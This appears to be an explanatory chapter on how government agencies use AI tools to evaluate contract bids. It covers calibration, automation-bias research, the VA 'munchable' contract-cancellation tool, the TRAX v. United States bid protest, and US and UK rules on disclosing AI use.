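Some tools attach a confidence figure to their outputs, such as "night cover missing, 90% confident". When a language model writes this figure, it generates the number the same way as the rest of the text, so the number may not reflect how often the tool is right. Agreement between repeated runs is not a reliable measure of accuracy either, because a tool can misread a table the same way every time.

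A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate. About 90% of the findings that a tool marks as 90% certain should be correct. To test this, an agency could collect 200 such findings from past competitions and have evaluators check each one against the bids. If they confirm 140, only 70% of the findings marked as 90% certain were correct. The agency would learn little from a much smaller sample, because with 20 findings even a perfectly calibrated tool could easily be 5 or 10 points off by luck.

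A tool's average accuracy can hide differences between groups. The tool might be right 95% of the time about large contractors and 60% of the time about small firms whose bids follow no standard format. For tools that score or rank bids, Roe and Turnipseed recommend checking calibration before use and, where feasible, comparing error rates across types of vendor. Calibration alone does not make a tool useful. A tool that gave every contract a 5% chance of corruption would be perfectly calibrated at the invented agency but would not help anyone decide which contract to investigate.

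Predictions are harder to test than findings. Suppose the tool gives a 90% chance that bidder B will miss its repair deadlines, and the agency picks bidder A partly for that reason. B never does the work, so nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. The agency can count outcomes only for firms that won, which are mostly firms the tool rated as safe. It may therefore learn little about how accurate the tool is on the bidders it warns against.

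The claim that A's night cover is worth $3 million can't be checked against any outcome, so "90% confident" could mean at most that nine out of ten evaluators would agree.

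## Do officials catch errors in AI recommendations?

An agency that cannot measure how often a tool is wrong relies on its evaluators to notice the errors. An evaluator who reads that B's staffing plan lacks night cover is supposed to check the plan, and the official who signs the award is supposed to exercise independent judgment. Researchers have tested whether people in similar positions catch such errors, but they have rarely tested contracting staff. The experiments described here involved members of the public, civil servants and child-welfare workers, so they apply to bid evaluation only by analogy. The evidence from contracting staff comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), where an engineer built an AI tool in 2025 to mark contracts for cancellation.

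### Two ways of trusting a tool too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice even when other evidence should raise doubts. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. For example, an evaluator might copy "no night cover" into the board's report even though the second page of B's staffing table lists a night shift. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem, such as uncovered weekends in A's plan, because the machine did not flag it.

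According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance on automated recommendations, and evaluation boards often face both. Having to answer to others for a decision reduces this overreliance, which is a small point in favor of bid protests. The paper also describes the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, where people prefer human judgment even with clear evidence that the machine is more accurate.

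Selective adherence means following advice when it fits what one already believes. An evaluator who thinks new firms are risky might accept a warning of "high risk of missed deadlines" about a newcomer but question the same warning about the incumbent. This can be hard to spot in the record because sometimes overruling the tool looks like healthy skepticism.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both tendencies in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people received a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the teachers. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

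The second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence was about as strong for the expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

The third experiment is the most relevant to government because its 1,345 participants were civil servants. It found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials might become less alert as memories of the scandal fade.

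These experiments found no automation bias, but participants could still have missed the errors. If 40% of participants had followed the misleading prediction from each source, the experiments would still have found no automation bias. The results suggest that officials won't defer to an AI report more than to a colleague's, but they provide much less evidence about how often officials would notice a mistake in either one.

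### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Seeing an AI tool's reasons may not help evaluators catch its errors. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested the effect of explanations on three datasets with an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

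An invented example shows how explanations can change people's behavior without improving their accuracy. Suppose evaluators check 100 findings from an AI report, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

| | Right findings accepted | Wrong findings rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 74 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 86 of 100 |
| With explanations | 78 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 86 of 100 |

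The explanations lead evaluators to accept four more right findings and four more wrong ones. The total number of correct decisions stays at 86, but the number of wrong findings in the board's report rises from 8 to 12. This could hurt the agency in a protest, because a losing bidder knows its own bid and can easily disprove a false statement about it.

A language model's rationale is this kind of persuasive explanation. If the rationale is that B's rota "fails to demonstrate adequate overnight coverage", the evaluator has a reason to agree but no new evidence. A reference to the page with the staffing table is more useful because the evaluator can check the claim more quickly. But it helps only if the evaluator turns to the page, and a citation can also make a claim look already checked.

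In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). If results follow a bell curve, the average combination would perform at about the 41st percentile of the results of the better one alone.

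An official can make a good tool's results worse by rejecting correct findings. Suppose a tool is right about 90 of 100 findings. An official corrects 5 of the 10 errors but also rejects 12 correct findings, leaving 83 right. The official caught half of the tool's errors, but the agency would have been better off accepting every finding.

Vaccaro and colleagues found losses like this when the AI was better than the people, and gains when the people were better. Combinations of people and AI also did worse at making decisions than at creating content. This is some reason to be more hopeful about a tool that helps officials draft documents than about one that helps them rate bids.

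Despite these results, AI may still improve procurement decisions. An agency is not allowed to leave an award to the AI alone, and an official using AI may do better than an unaided official even if the AI alone would do better still. In the grant-review tests, language models missed most of the flaws that researchers had planted. If careful evaluators find more of those flaws than the models do, bid evaluation may be among the tasks where combining the two helps. Adding human judgment is more likely to worsen results on routine work that software does very accurately, such as matching invoices to claims.

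Newer studies do not show that better AI has solved the problem. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new experiments appear, found that people working with AI did worse than the better of the people alone or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations in the experiments that also tested the AI alone. The margin of error (0.18 to 0.52) overlaps with that of the 2024 estimate (0.07 to 0.39), so the two figures do not establish that the loss has grown. AI agents selected the studies and extracted the data with minimal human involvement, so the new figure depends partly on AI output that people may not have checked closely.

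### Committing to a judgment before seeing the advice

*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, tests "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's advice and make people think for themselves. In one version, participants made their own decision first, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their answer. In another, they saw the recommendation only if they asked for it. In a third, they had to wait for it.

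The experiment asked 199 participants to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal by replacing an ingredient. They followed wrong recommendations less often under the forcing designs than when they simply received a recommendation with an explanation. Similarly, a bid evaluator might rate B's staffing and write down the reasons before opening the AI report. An evaluator who had listed a night shift and then read in the report that there was none would easily notice the contradiction. The method would also help with omissions, because the evaluator may have already noticed strengths in the bid that the report leaves out.

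However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, and warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance. An agency that chose the tool its evaluators liked best might therefore pick the one that made them least careful.

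The benefits were also uneven, and people who enjoy demanding thought, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition", gained the most. An agency therefore can't assume that every member of an evaluation board would benefit equally. People may also defend a first answer because they have already written it down, which would make them more likely to reject correct advice.

For agencies, the biggest drawback is probably the time required. If evaluators must read twenty long proposals before they open the AI summaries, the summaries save them little reading. An agency could limit this independent review to the most important criteria, such as staffing in the invented competition, and accept a higher risk of error elsewhere. But it would have to choose those criteria before seeing the AI report, since otherwise the tool's emphasis might determine what evaluators check independently.

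### When human review makes a bad tool look safe

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that relying on human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that the vast majority of the evidence shows people cannot reliably protect against algorithms' errors, biases and inflexibility, so rules that require oversight usually do not provide the protection they are meant to.

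Green then argues that requiring officials to review a tool's output legitimizes the tool and reduces the pressure on the people who built it or chose it. An agency that would otherwise hesitate to buy a flawed tool may feel safe doing so because an official will check each output. If something goes wrong, the vendor can say the tool only gave advice, and senior managers can blame the official who accepted it.

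In the invented competition, a vendor might admit that its tool sometimes misses pages in staffing tables but say that evaluators always verify its findings. The agency buys the tool and cuts the time allowed for evaluation because the tool is supposed to save time. An evaluator with eight bids and one afternoon then accepts the false weakness in B's plan, a mistake the agency made more likely by leaving so little time to check.

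Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that their planned form of human oversight works. He thinks the public should then be able to review that justification before the agency adopts the tool. He does not propose letting the algorithm decide alone. To test oversight of a bid-evaluation tool, an agency could plant false findings in AI reports on old competitions and count how many its evaluators catch under normal deadlines.

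*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* is the best reply to Green. It studied child-abuse hotline staff who used a risk score to help decide which calls to pass on for investigation. Because of a technical fault, the tool showed some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. These were real decisions by experienced workers, so the study is better evidence about professionals than an online experiment with volunteers.

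The hotline staff also had information besides the score, including what the caller had told them. Evaluators who can check a finding against the bid are even better placed to catch errors. Much of the evidence behind Green's criticism concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, so the criticism applies less to findings that evaluators can check, provided they have time to do so.

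The study does not justify oversight rules that merely require a human reviewer. The hotline staff were less likely to follow wrong scores, but that does not mean they caught most of them. They also had relevant experience and the authority to disagree, which many oversight rules do not guarantee. Green therefore still seems right to demand evidence before adoption, even if he is too pessimistic about what reviewers with that experience and authority can do.

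### The tool that marked contracts as "munchable"

In February 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, assigned Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, to the VA. He started on March 17 and the next day wrote the first version of an AI tool for reviewing contracts. The news organization ProPublica obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts, and published its investigation in June.

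The tool ran each contract through an OpenAI language model twice. On the first pass, the model extracted details such as the contract's total value. On the second, it decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. Both times, it received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it.

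The instructions were to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag diversity programs and work that VA staff could easily do themselves. The model also had to judge whether prices were reasonable without information about normal prices. Many key terms were defined vaguely or not at all. The instructions also included corrections based on earlier mistakes, all for cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Corrections in only one direction would tend to increase false alarms.

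Some of the model's errors were basic. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct figures were available in public databases. It also flagged contracts for internet service on the grounds that they were too far removed from clinical care.

In another case, the model labeled every field "not found" but still marked the contract as munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. A reviewer who read the model's stated reason carefully could have seen that the recommendation was a guess.

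The VA defended the review as a "commonsense precedent". Lavingia said he gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top, and that the department canceled nothing "without human review". He also said that staff later corrected the wrong values. In a statement to ProPublica, the VA described "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by contracting officials, senior leaders and the career experts responsible for the contracts. These accounts don't include how much time reviewers had for each contract or how many flags they rejected.

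Wrong dollar values were probably the easiest errors to catch, since a reviewer could check them against a database. Judging whether VA staff could take over a contractor's work is much harder, because the reviewer would need to know who was available and what other work would suffer. Lavingia acknowledged that a hiring freeze prevented the VA from replacing contractors with new hires.

### How many of the flagged contracts did the VA cancel?

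The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the VA had canceled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. The true number may be higher because the VA had not published a complete list of cancellations. But the overlap doesn't prove that the VA canceled any of these contracts because of the tool.

The Global Investigative Journalism Network describes AI as having had a "prominent role" in choosing which contracts to cut. Lavingia's tool cannot have influenced the choice of the 585 contracts in the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025), because the department announced those cancellations in early March, about two weeks before he wrote his code.

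By June 2025, Democratic members of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs had counted 655 canceled contracts. Even if the tool had flagged all of them, about two-thirds of the contracts it flagged would still have been in place, so officials did not cancel everything on its list. But this does not show that they kept the right contracts, or even that they reviewed the whole list. A contract may have survived because a reviewer spotted an error, a hospital complained, or nobody got to it.

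Some VA staff described hurried reviews, but those took place before the tool existed. One employee recalled having only a few hours to justify keeping a service. An internal email limited justifications to 255 characters. Many people at the VA said they could not see who made the final decisions.

The VA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, later described the same kind of pressure. According to Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026), officials received instructions on February 21, 2025, to review 1,049 contract actions in less than 11 hours. Four days later, DOGE representatives and VA advisers ordered terminations even though some reviews were unfinished. The number of proposed terminations fell as the reviews continued, which suggests that staff could stop some cancellations when they had time to object.

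The inspector general examined 2,210 contract actions from the wider cancellation effort. The VA had left 1,675 in place, terminated 435, and terminated but later reinstated another 100. One of the reinstated contracts paid for audits of invoices from contractors who carry out disability examinations. The VA ended it on February 25, before Lavingia arrived, and restored it about six months later. The reversal is therefore evidence of the risks of rushed review, not of errors in his tool.

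The inspector general also found that the VA had generally followed federal acquisition requirements, even though some staff had only hours to do hundreds of reviews (Heckman, *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, 2026). The February reviews didn't involve an AI tool, but the finding fits Green's concern about oversight rules. An agency can complete the required steps without giving reviewers enough time to exercise much judgment.

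In a letter published by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025), two senators had asked the inspector general to examine the role of AI. Military Times reports no finding on that question. Measuring how well VA staff caught the tool's errors would require a record, for each flagged contract, of the tool's reason, the reviewer's decision and the evidence behind that decision. Contractors wanted similar information, and after Lavingia published his code online, some wrote to ask him how to protect their contracts or why they had lost them.

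## What can a losing bidder learn and challenge?

Contractors could study the VA's "munchable" tool because its author had published the code, but a losing bidder usually knows only what the agency tells it and, if it sues, what a judge orders the agency to hand over. The fullest test so far is *TRAX International v. United States*. In September 2026, the Court of Federal Claims made the Army produce AI reports that it had tried to keep out of the case, but TRAX still lost.

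### The White Sands award

In May 2025, the Army asked for proposals to provide support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Three firms responded, including Southwest Range Services, which already had the work, and TRAX, the company that kept a $780 million Army contract after a cheaper rival protested. This time, TRAX's price was lower than Southwest's.

The most important criterion was "mission capability". It had two parts: management and staffing, and continuity of operations, meaning how smoothly the firm would take over. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) gives the results:

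| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing | Outstanding: 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | Outstanding: 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths |
| Continuity of operations | Good: 2 strengths, 1 weakness | Outstanding: 3 significant strengths |
| Evaluated cost | $420.0 million | $449.4 million |

The source selection authority saw no meaningful difference between the firms on past performance or small-business participation. He chose Southwest Range because he thought its technical advantages were worth the extra $29.4 million.

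TRAX's one weakness turned out to be a mistake. The evaluation board had criticized TRAX for planning to mirror the range's organizational structure when it took over the existing staff. TRAX replied that it had mentioned "mirroring" only once, in a different section of its proposal, and had proposed no such plan. The Army conceded that it had "errantly assigned" the weakness but called this a "harmless error". (Federal News Network attributes that phrase to GAO, which was quoting the Army.)

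GAO agreed that the mistake had not hurt TRAX's chances. The source selection authority had listed the weakness but cited only Southwest Range's strengths to explain his preference. Continuity was the less important half of the criterion, and without the weakness TRAX would still have had fewer and lesser strengths in both halves. In the invented competition, by contrast, B's missing night cover is the only reason to pay more for A, so a similar mistake there would decide who won.

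GAO is assuming that a flaw didn't influence the official if he didn't discuss it in his comparison. That isn't always true, but a reviewer has little other evidence, and in this case the count of strengths supported the same conclusion.

TRAX also challenged some of the strengths the Army had found in the winning proposal. It argued that Southwest Range had offered to keep only 97% of the existing workforce, not the 100% the Army credited it with. GAO read the proposal and found that the 97% described how many workers had stayed when an earlier contract began in 2019. The Army had also credited Southwest Range with having few layers of management. GAO compared the two organization charts and found an extra layer in TRAX's. Both checks would have had the same result if an AI tool had written the Army's findings.

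### What TRAX alleged about AI

TRAX then sued in late July. According to Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (2026), its complaint alleged that the Army's AI had hallucinated (invented facts) several times and made TRAX's bid look weaker than it was. TRAX wrote that the mistaken weakness "appears to be a classic AI hallucination" and that nobody on the board had checked the invented references to its proposal.

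It was reasonable to suspect AI, since the Army had not explained how the mistake happened. The Army said the source selection authority had not used AI, but according to TRAX, the Army "refused to say" whether the board had. TRAX argued that this mattered because the authority had simply adopted the board's findings. But the mistake alone did not show that AI had caused it, because a tired evaluator can also attribute a plan to the wrong firm.

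No court or agency has found that AI produced the weakness. The Army conceded the error but not that AI caused it, and GAO's decision does not discuss AI. Evidence about the Army's tool emerged only in court.

### How the AI reports got into the case

During the competition, an Army analyst tested the FAST TRACK platform by having it evaluate all three proposals. The Army described this as a trial for future competitions. According to National Law Review, the government first told the court that the evaluation board had seen only one of the platform's three reports and found it "not useable". The government argued that the reports had never entered the contract file or played any part in the decision.

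Later declarations (written statements made under penalty of perjury) changed that account. The reports on TRAX and Southwest Range had also gone to the contracting officer and two board members. The trial had therefore given AI evaluations of real bids to people working on the award.

The court ordered the Army to add the reports to the administrative record, the set of documents on which the judge reviews an award. The reports compared the merits of the actual proposals, so they were relevant to the decision. The court also found that the tool had probably produced them during the evaluation, not afterwards, as the government claimed. It treated all three reports as considered by the decision-makers, because the whole board had met to look at one and the other two had gone to the contracting officer and two board members.

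The court based its view of the timing on several passages in the Army's evaluation of the third bidder that matched the AI report on that bidder almost sentence for sentence. This was apparently the report that the board had called unusable. Matching text does not show which version came first, because an analyst could have given the tool the board's draft. A dated copy of the report and the instructions that produced it would have settled the question much more easily.

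Before the ruling, Ira Rushing of the law firm Tully Rinckey told Federal News Network that TRAX might be the first company to force the government to hand over AI information through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial. Discovery is less common in bid protests than in ordinary lawsuits because judges mostly review the agency's existing file. TRAX got the reports because they belonged in that file from the start.

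### Considering a report and relying on it

Officials consider an AI report when they receive and review it as part of the evaluation. They rely on it when they use it to support a finding or the choice of winner. If the contracting officer in the invented competition reads the AI report on B, decides it is worthless and never mentions it again, the officer has considered the report but not relied on it. If the board copies the line about missing night cover into its own report, and the source selection authority pays $3 million more because of that line, the agency has relied on the AI report.

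Under the ruling, a report belongs in the record if the agency considered it, even if the agency did not rely on it. Otherwise the agency could withhold a report by denying that it had relied on it, and the bidder would have no way to test that claim. An agency might object that this discourages experiments, since the results of even a failed test could end up in court. It can avoid most of that risk by testing tools on old competitions, or by keeping the results from anyone working on a live one.

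National Law Review notes that the ruling gives bidders no general right to every AI-related document and does not require agencies to preserve every AI analysis. A bidder still has to connect a report to a specific allegation. Another judge could also rule differently, because the Court of Federal Claims is a trial court whose judges do not have to follow each other's decisions.

### Why TRAX still lost

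The sentence-for-sentence matches were the strongest evidence of copying, but they concerned the third bidder. The AI reports on TRAX and Southwest Range barely overlapped with the Army's evaluations of those two firms. TRAX identified no error in the challenged findings that it could trace to the tool. The court refused to give the Army's findings less deference merely because evaluators might have used AI.

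The small overlap is evidence against TRAX's original theory. If evaluators had copied the false weakness from FAST TRACK, a matching passage would probably have appeared in the report on TRAX. Evaluators could still have used another tool or paraphrased the report, but TRAX had to show more than a possibility.

In this case, the protester had to prove that something had gone wrong, although Rushing had expected that agencies would "have to prove a human meaningfully reviewed" whatever AI produced. National Law Review nevertheless suggests that a record that doesn't explain the evaluators' ratings could support a protest even without proof that AI caused a specific error. The protest would then rest on an ordinary failure to give reasons, as in *Eleit*.

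To overturn an award, a bidder generally has to show an error and prejudice, meaning that without the error it would have had a substantial chance of winning. Proof that evaluators used AI establishes neither. In the invented competition, the outcome would depend on three facts:

| B's staffing plan | Why the official chose A | Likely result of a protest |
|---|---|---|
| Has no night shift | Night cover | B loses, even if AI wrote the finding |
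| Has a night shift on page two | Night cover | B has a strong case, even if a person made the mistake |
| Has a night shift on page two | Several other strengths | B has found an error but may not be able to show prejudice |

TRAX was in the third position when it protested to GAO. It could point to a conceded error, but the winner had many other advantages. The same thing happens when nobody mentions AI. *Judge Rejects Protest Over $152M Military Scrap Sale* (Setty, 2026) reports that the court found the Defense Logistics Agency's evaluation irrational but denied the protest because the losing firm had not shown prejudice.

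AI use could matter more directly if a protester could show that no official exercised the independent judgment that FAR 15.308 requires. For example, the board might have pasted in every finding within minutes of receiving the AI report and never opened the bid. TRAX had no such evidence about its own evaluation. The third bidder would have had a better starting point, but it would still have needed to show that it could have won the contract under a proper evaluation.

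### When the government's account changes

The dispute over the declarations continued after the decision on the award. On October 5, 2026, the court issued a separate order asking for more information about them. Three days later, *Gov't Attys Could Face Sanctions Over AI Use Omissions* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported that the judge had ordered four government attorneys to explain why they should not face sanctions for misrepresenting the Army's use of AI. The judge had not sanctioned anyone at that point. The attorneys may have repeated what Army staff told them without knowing that the account was incomplete.

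That might not be a full defense. In an earlier protest by another contractor, Oak Grove, the Army left two important documents out of the record. One was a government report showing that a firm ranked ahead of Oak Grove was ineligible. The other was a letter removing the chair of the evaluation board, which indicated that the chair had not evaluated the proposals fairly. The government argued that it had believed in good faith that the record was proper, but PubKGroup concludes from the case that a court can impose sanctions without finding bad faith.

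A bidder can rarely tell that a document is missing from a file it has never seen. If no one had challenged the first declarations in *TRAX*, people outside the government would not have learned how closely the third bidder's evaluation matched the AI report. Before telling a court that the board saw only one report, an agency lawyer therefore needs to ask everyone involved in the competition which tools they used and what they received.

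### Finding evidence in time

A losing bidder's first chance to ask about AI is the debriefing. Under the codified FAR, the agency must tell the firm about significant weaknesses in its bid, disclose the firm's rating and the winner's, and summarize the reasons for the award. It must also answer relevant questions about whether it followed proper procedures. It must not compare the bids point by point or reveal a competitor's trade secrets.

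National Law Review suggests that bidders ask whether the agency generated AI reports on their proposals, when it did so, and who received them. An agency might reply that the question is irrelevant because no procurement procedure covers AI. That reply would be weak if the solicitation promised that people would evaluate the bids, and stronger if it didn't mention who would evaluate them. Even a refusal to answer may help a bidder decide what to request later.

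TRAX knew its own proposal, so it could dispute the false weakness in its first protest, before it had any AI report. An omitted strength is harder for a bidder to spot, because the debriefing may not mention that part of the bid. B would have to go through its proposal and ask why the agency gave it no credit for an unusual maintenance method.

A bidder needs more than suspicion to challenge an agency's use of AI. In *Salient CRGT*, which GAO decided on January 5, 2026, the protester claimed that the agency had "improperly relied upon artificial intelligence (AI), rather than agency evaluators". It then abandoned the claim, apparently because it lacked supporting information, according to Burr & Forman. GAO therefore didn't decide whether the agency had used AI or whether doing so would have been improper.

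Part of Salient's difficulty is that a bidder needs specific facts to make a convincing allegation about AI, and most of those facts are in the agency's files. At GAO, the agency must produce documents relevant to the protest, and the protester can ask for more. A request for "the AI evaluation of our staffing plan that the board received before its final meeting" is more likely to succeed than a request for everything about AI. But the bidder can make a request that specific only if it already has some idea of what happened.

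Lawyers often see more of the file than their clients do, because GAO and the court issue protective orders that let approved lawyers read competitors' confidential material but not pass it on. B's lawyer might read the AI report on A but be unable to show it to B's operations manager, who would be most likely to notice that the tool had analyzed a shift pattern incorrectly. An outside expert can sometimes review the report instead, if the protective order allows it.

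Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but a request is a poor substitute for a protest. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond, and it can withhold trade secrets and many internal deliberations. A firm has to act within days of the award or the debriefing to pause the contract automatically while GAO considers a protest. The records may arrive after the winner has been working for months.

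### Reports that nobody keeps

The ruling in *TRAX* helps a losing bidder only if the report still exists. The Special Operations Command told bidders in its solicitation that its system would not save report data. Burr & Forman asks how a losing bidder could test whether the tool was adequate if a judge cannot see what it produced. The firm also objects that the solicitation refers to "appropriate safeguards and authorizations" without specifying them.

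The command may have had a good reason for the rule, since bids contain trade secrets and a system that keeps no copies has less to leak. But an agency can protect those secrets by saving the report on its own restricted servers, as it does with the bids themselves. Deleting the only copy destroys evidence that the agency, as well as the bidder, might need. For example, an official accused of copying a false finding from the AI report would be unable to show that the report never contained it.

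Federal law already limits what agencies may throw away. The Federal Records Act requires them to document their decisions adequately. Under the National Archives' rules, drafts and other working files count as records if staff circulated them for official purposes and they contain unique information that helps explain a decision. An AI report that goes to the contracting officer and two board members, as in *TRAX*, seems to meet the first condition. It meets the second only if it adds something to the final evaluation. A report that only its creator sees probably isn't covered.

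An agency could argue that AI output is like an evaluator's rough notes, which GAO has generally let agencies discard if the board's final report explains the evaluation well enough. The comparison works for a private summary that helped someone find a page, but much less well for a report that recommends ratings to the whole board, because the board's final text may be a lightly edited copy of that report. An agency that deletes such a report once it expects a protest also risks a finding that it destroyed evidence.

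The agency's ability to connect the output to the competition matters more than how long it keeps the output. A judge can learn little from a file named "summary-final" without knowing its date and who received it. The White Sands dispute depended on when the tool produced the reports and who saw them, and an ordinary access log could have shown both.

### What agencies must disclose about their tools

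The main federal rules on agencies' use of AI are in two memoranda that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. M-25-21 requires most civilian agencies to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses and sets extra requirements for uses it calls "high-impact".

For those uses, the agency must test the tool before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight. People affected by a decision should be able to get human review and appeal where appropriate. The agency must stop using a tool that doesn't comply, unless it grants a waiver. Small, time-limited pilots can be exempt, and a civilian agency might claim that exemption for a trial like the one at White Sands.

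The memorandum treats a use of AI as high-impact only if the output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects certain interests, including civil rights, health and safety, access to employment or credit, and access to critical government services or resources. If an agency's evaluators read the bids themselves, it can argue that the AI's output wasn't a principal basis for the decision. It can also argue that a commercial contract isn't one of the protected interests, since the memorandum doesn't list bid evaluation among the uses it presumes to be high-impact.

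That argument can be made, but it would not clearly succeed. The definition covers effects on companies as well as individuals, and a large award can decide whether a small contractor stays in business. A use can also be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an official's signature alone does not avoid the label. A tool that only checks page limits would fall outside the category.

The high-impact duties do not require an agency to tell bidders in the solicitation that it will use AI. A protester would struggle to win by showing that an agency ignored the memorandum, since GAO and the courts generally enforce procurement laws and regulations, not internal policy. An impact assessment or a failed test could still be useful evidence. For example, if an agency's own testing showed that the tool regularly missed second pages of staffing tables, B's complaint about a missed page would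 be far more believable.

According to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026), an industry lawyer expects more protests over AI but thinks misuse could be hard to prove if agencies don't report their tools as high-impact. The civilian inventories partly support this concern. Agencies gave that label to only one of the uses Timm counted, and not to the Department of Health and Human Services tool that helps draft technical evaluations. The other uses may still be labeled correctly, since many of the tools do minor clerical work.

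An inventory describes tools in general and doesn't list the competitions in which officials used them. A bidder who reads that GSA is developing a vendor-risk tool cannot tell whether GSA applied it to the bidder's company. Entries can also go out of date between annual editions. Defense One writes that the Defense Department increasingly uses AI in "high-impact" bid evaluations, but the department doesn't have to publish an inventory.

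Notice of AI use in the solicitation would be more useful. Alan Chvotkin, a lawyer at Protorae Law, told Federal News Network that agencies should disclose whether and where they will use AI, and how people will validate its recommendations. He doubts that agencies would reveal much, and thinks the notice probably wouldn't change how firms write their proposals. If it did, firms might write for the tool by repeating the solicitation's exact wording in their headings. That seems acceptable, because firms already do this for human evaluators.

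### When the vendor owns the secret

Even an agency that wants to answer a bidder's questions may lack the information to do so. In the leading American case on this problem, Houston's school district judged teachers partly by scores that a software company, SAS, calculated from their students' test results. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recompute a score. The district also said that correcting one teacher's data would mean rerunning the analysis for everyone, which could change other teachers' scores.

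In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge ruled that the teachers could take their due process claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge did not order SAS to reveal how it calculated the scores. He wrote that the proper remedy for a secret algorithm that denied due process would be to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as nobody could verify them.

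A losing bidder can't simply make the same claim as the teachers, whose case depended on a constitutionally protected interest in keeping their jobs. A firm normally has no such interest in a contract it hasn't won. The ruling also came before trial, so it did not settle whether the district had violated the Constitution.

But the judge's approach to trade secrecy could also apply to procurement. If the agency has no other way to support a supplier score produced by a secret formula, a court could bar it from basing the award on that score without making the vendor disclose the formula. The agency would then have to defend the award on other grounds or evaluate the bids again.

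Agencies can obtain some information by contract. For AI bought under newer solicitations, M-25-22 tells them to make sure they can monitor a tool's performance, settle who owns the data and outputs, and avoid depending on one vendor. For high-impact uses, the contract must also let the agency meet the testing and oversight duties. Vendors may not train commercial models on an agency's nonpublic data without the agency's consent. This matters to bidders because the agency may upload their proposals.

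Another OMB memorandum, M-26-04, issued in December 2025, covers large language models. It directs agencies to obtain a vendor's acceptable-use policy, user guidance and documents such as a "model card", which describes how the vendor built and tested a model. It also tells them to avoid demanding highly sensitive technical details, such as the model's internal numerical values. This compromise is sensible for most purposes, since a judge could not work out a rating from those values.

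However, a model card covers the model in general, so it won't contain the report on B, the instructions an evaluator typed or when the board received the result. An agency needs a separate contract term that lets it save and export those records, and permission to show them to a court under a protective order. Without that permission, the agency might have to choose between its duty to the court and its contract with the vendor.

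### Britain's public records of algorithms

The United Kingdom asks for more detail about each tool. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact directly with the public. Many other public bodies that provide public services must do the same. Each record names the tool's owner and supplier, describes its data and risks, and explains how staff use its output and how people can appeal.

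A losing bidder could learn more from a record like this than from a line in an American inventory. If the record included a rule that evaluators must rate a bid before they see the AI output, B could ask the authority whether its evaluators had followed it. The standard emphasizes the public, so whether it covers tools that rank companies' bids may be open to argument. Departments may also withhold sensitive information, and the requirement comes from government policy, not from a statute that gives bidders a right to sue.

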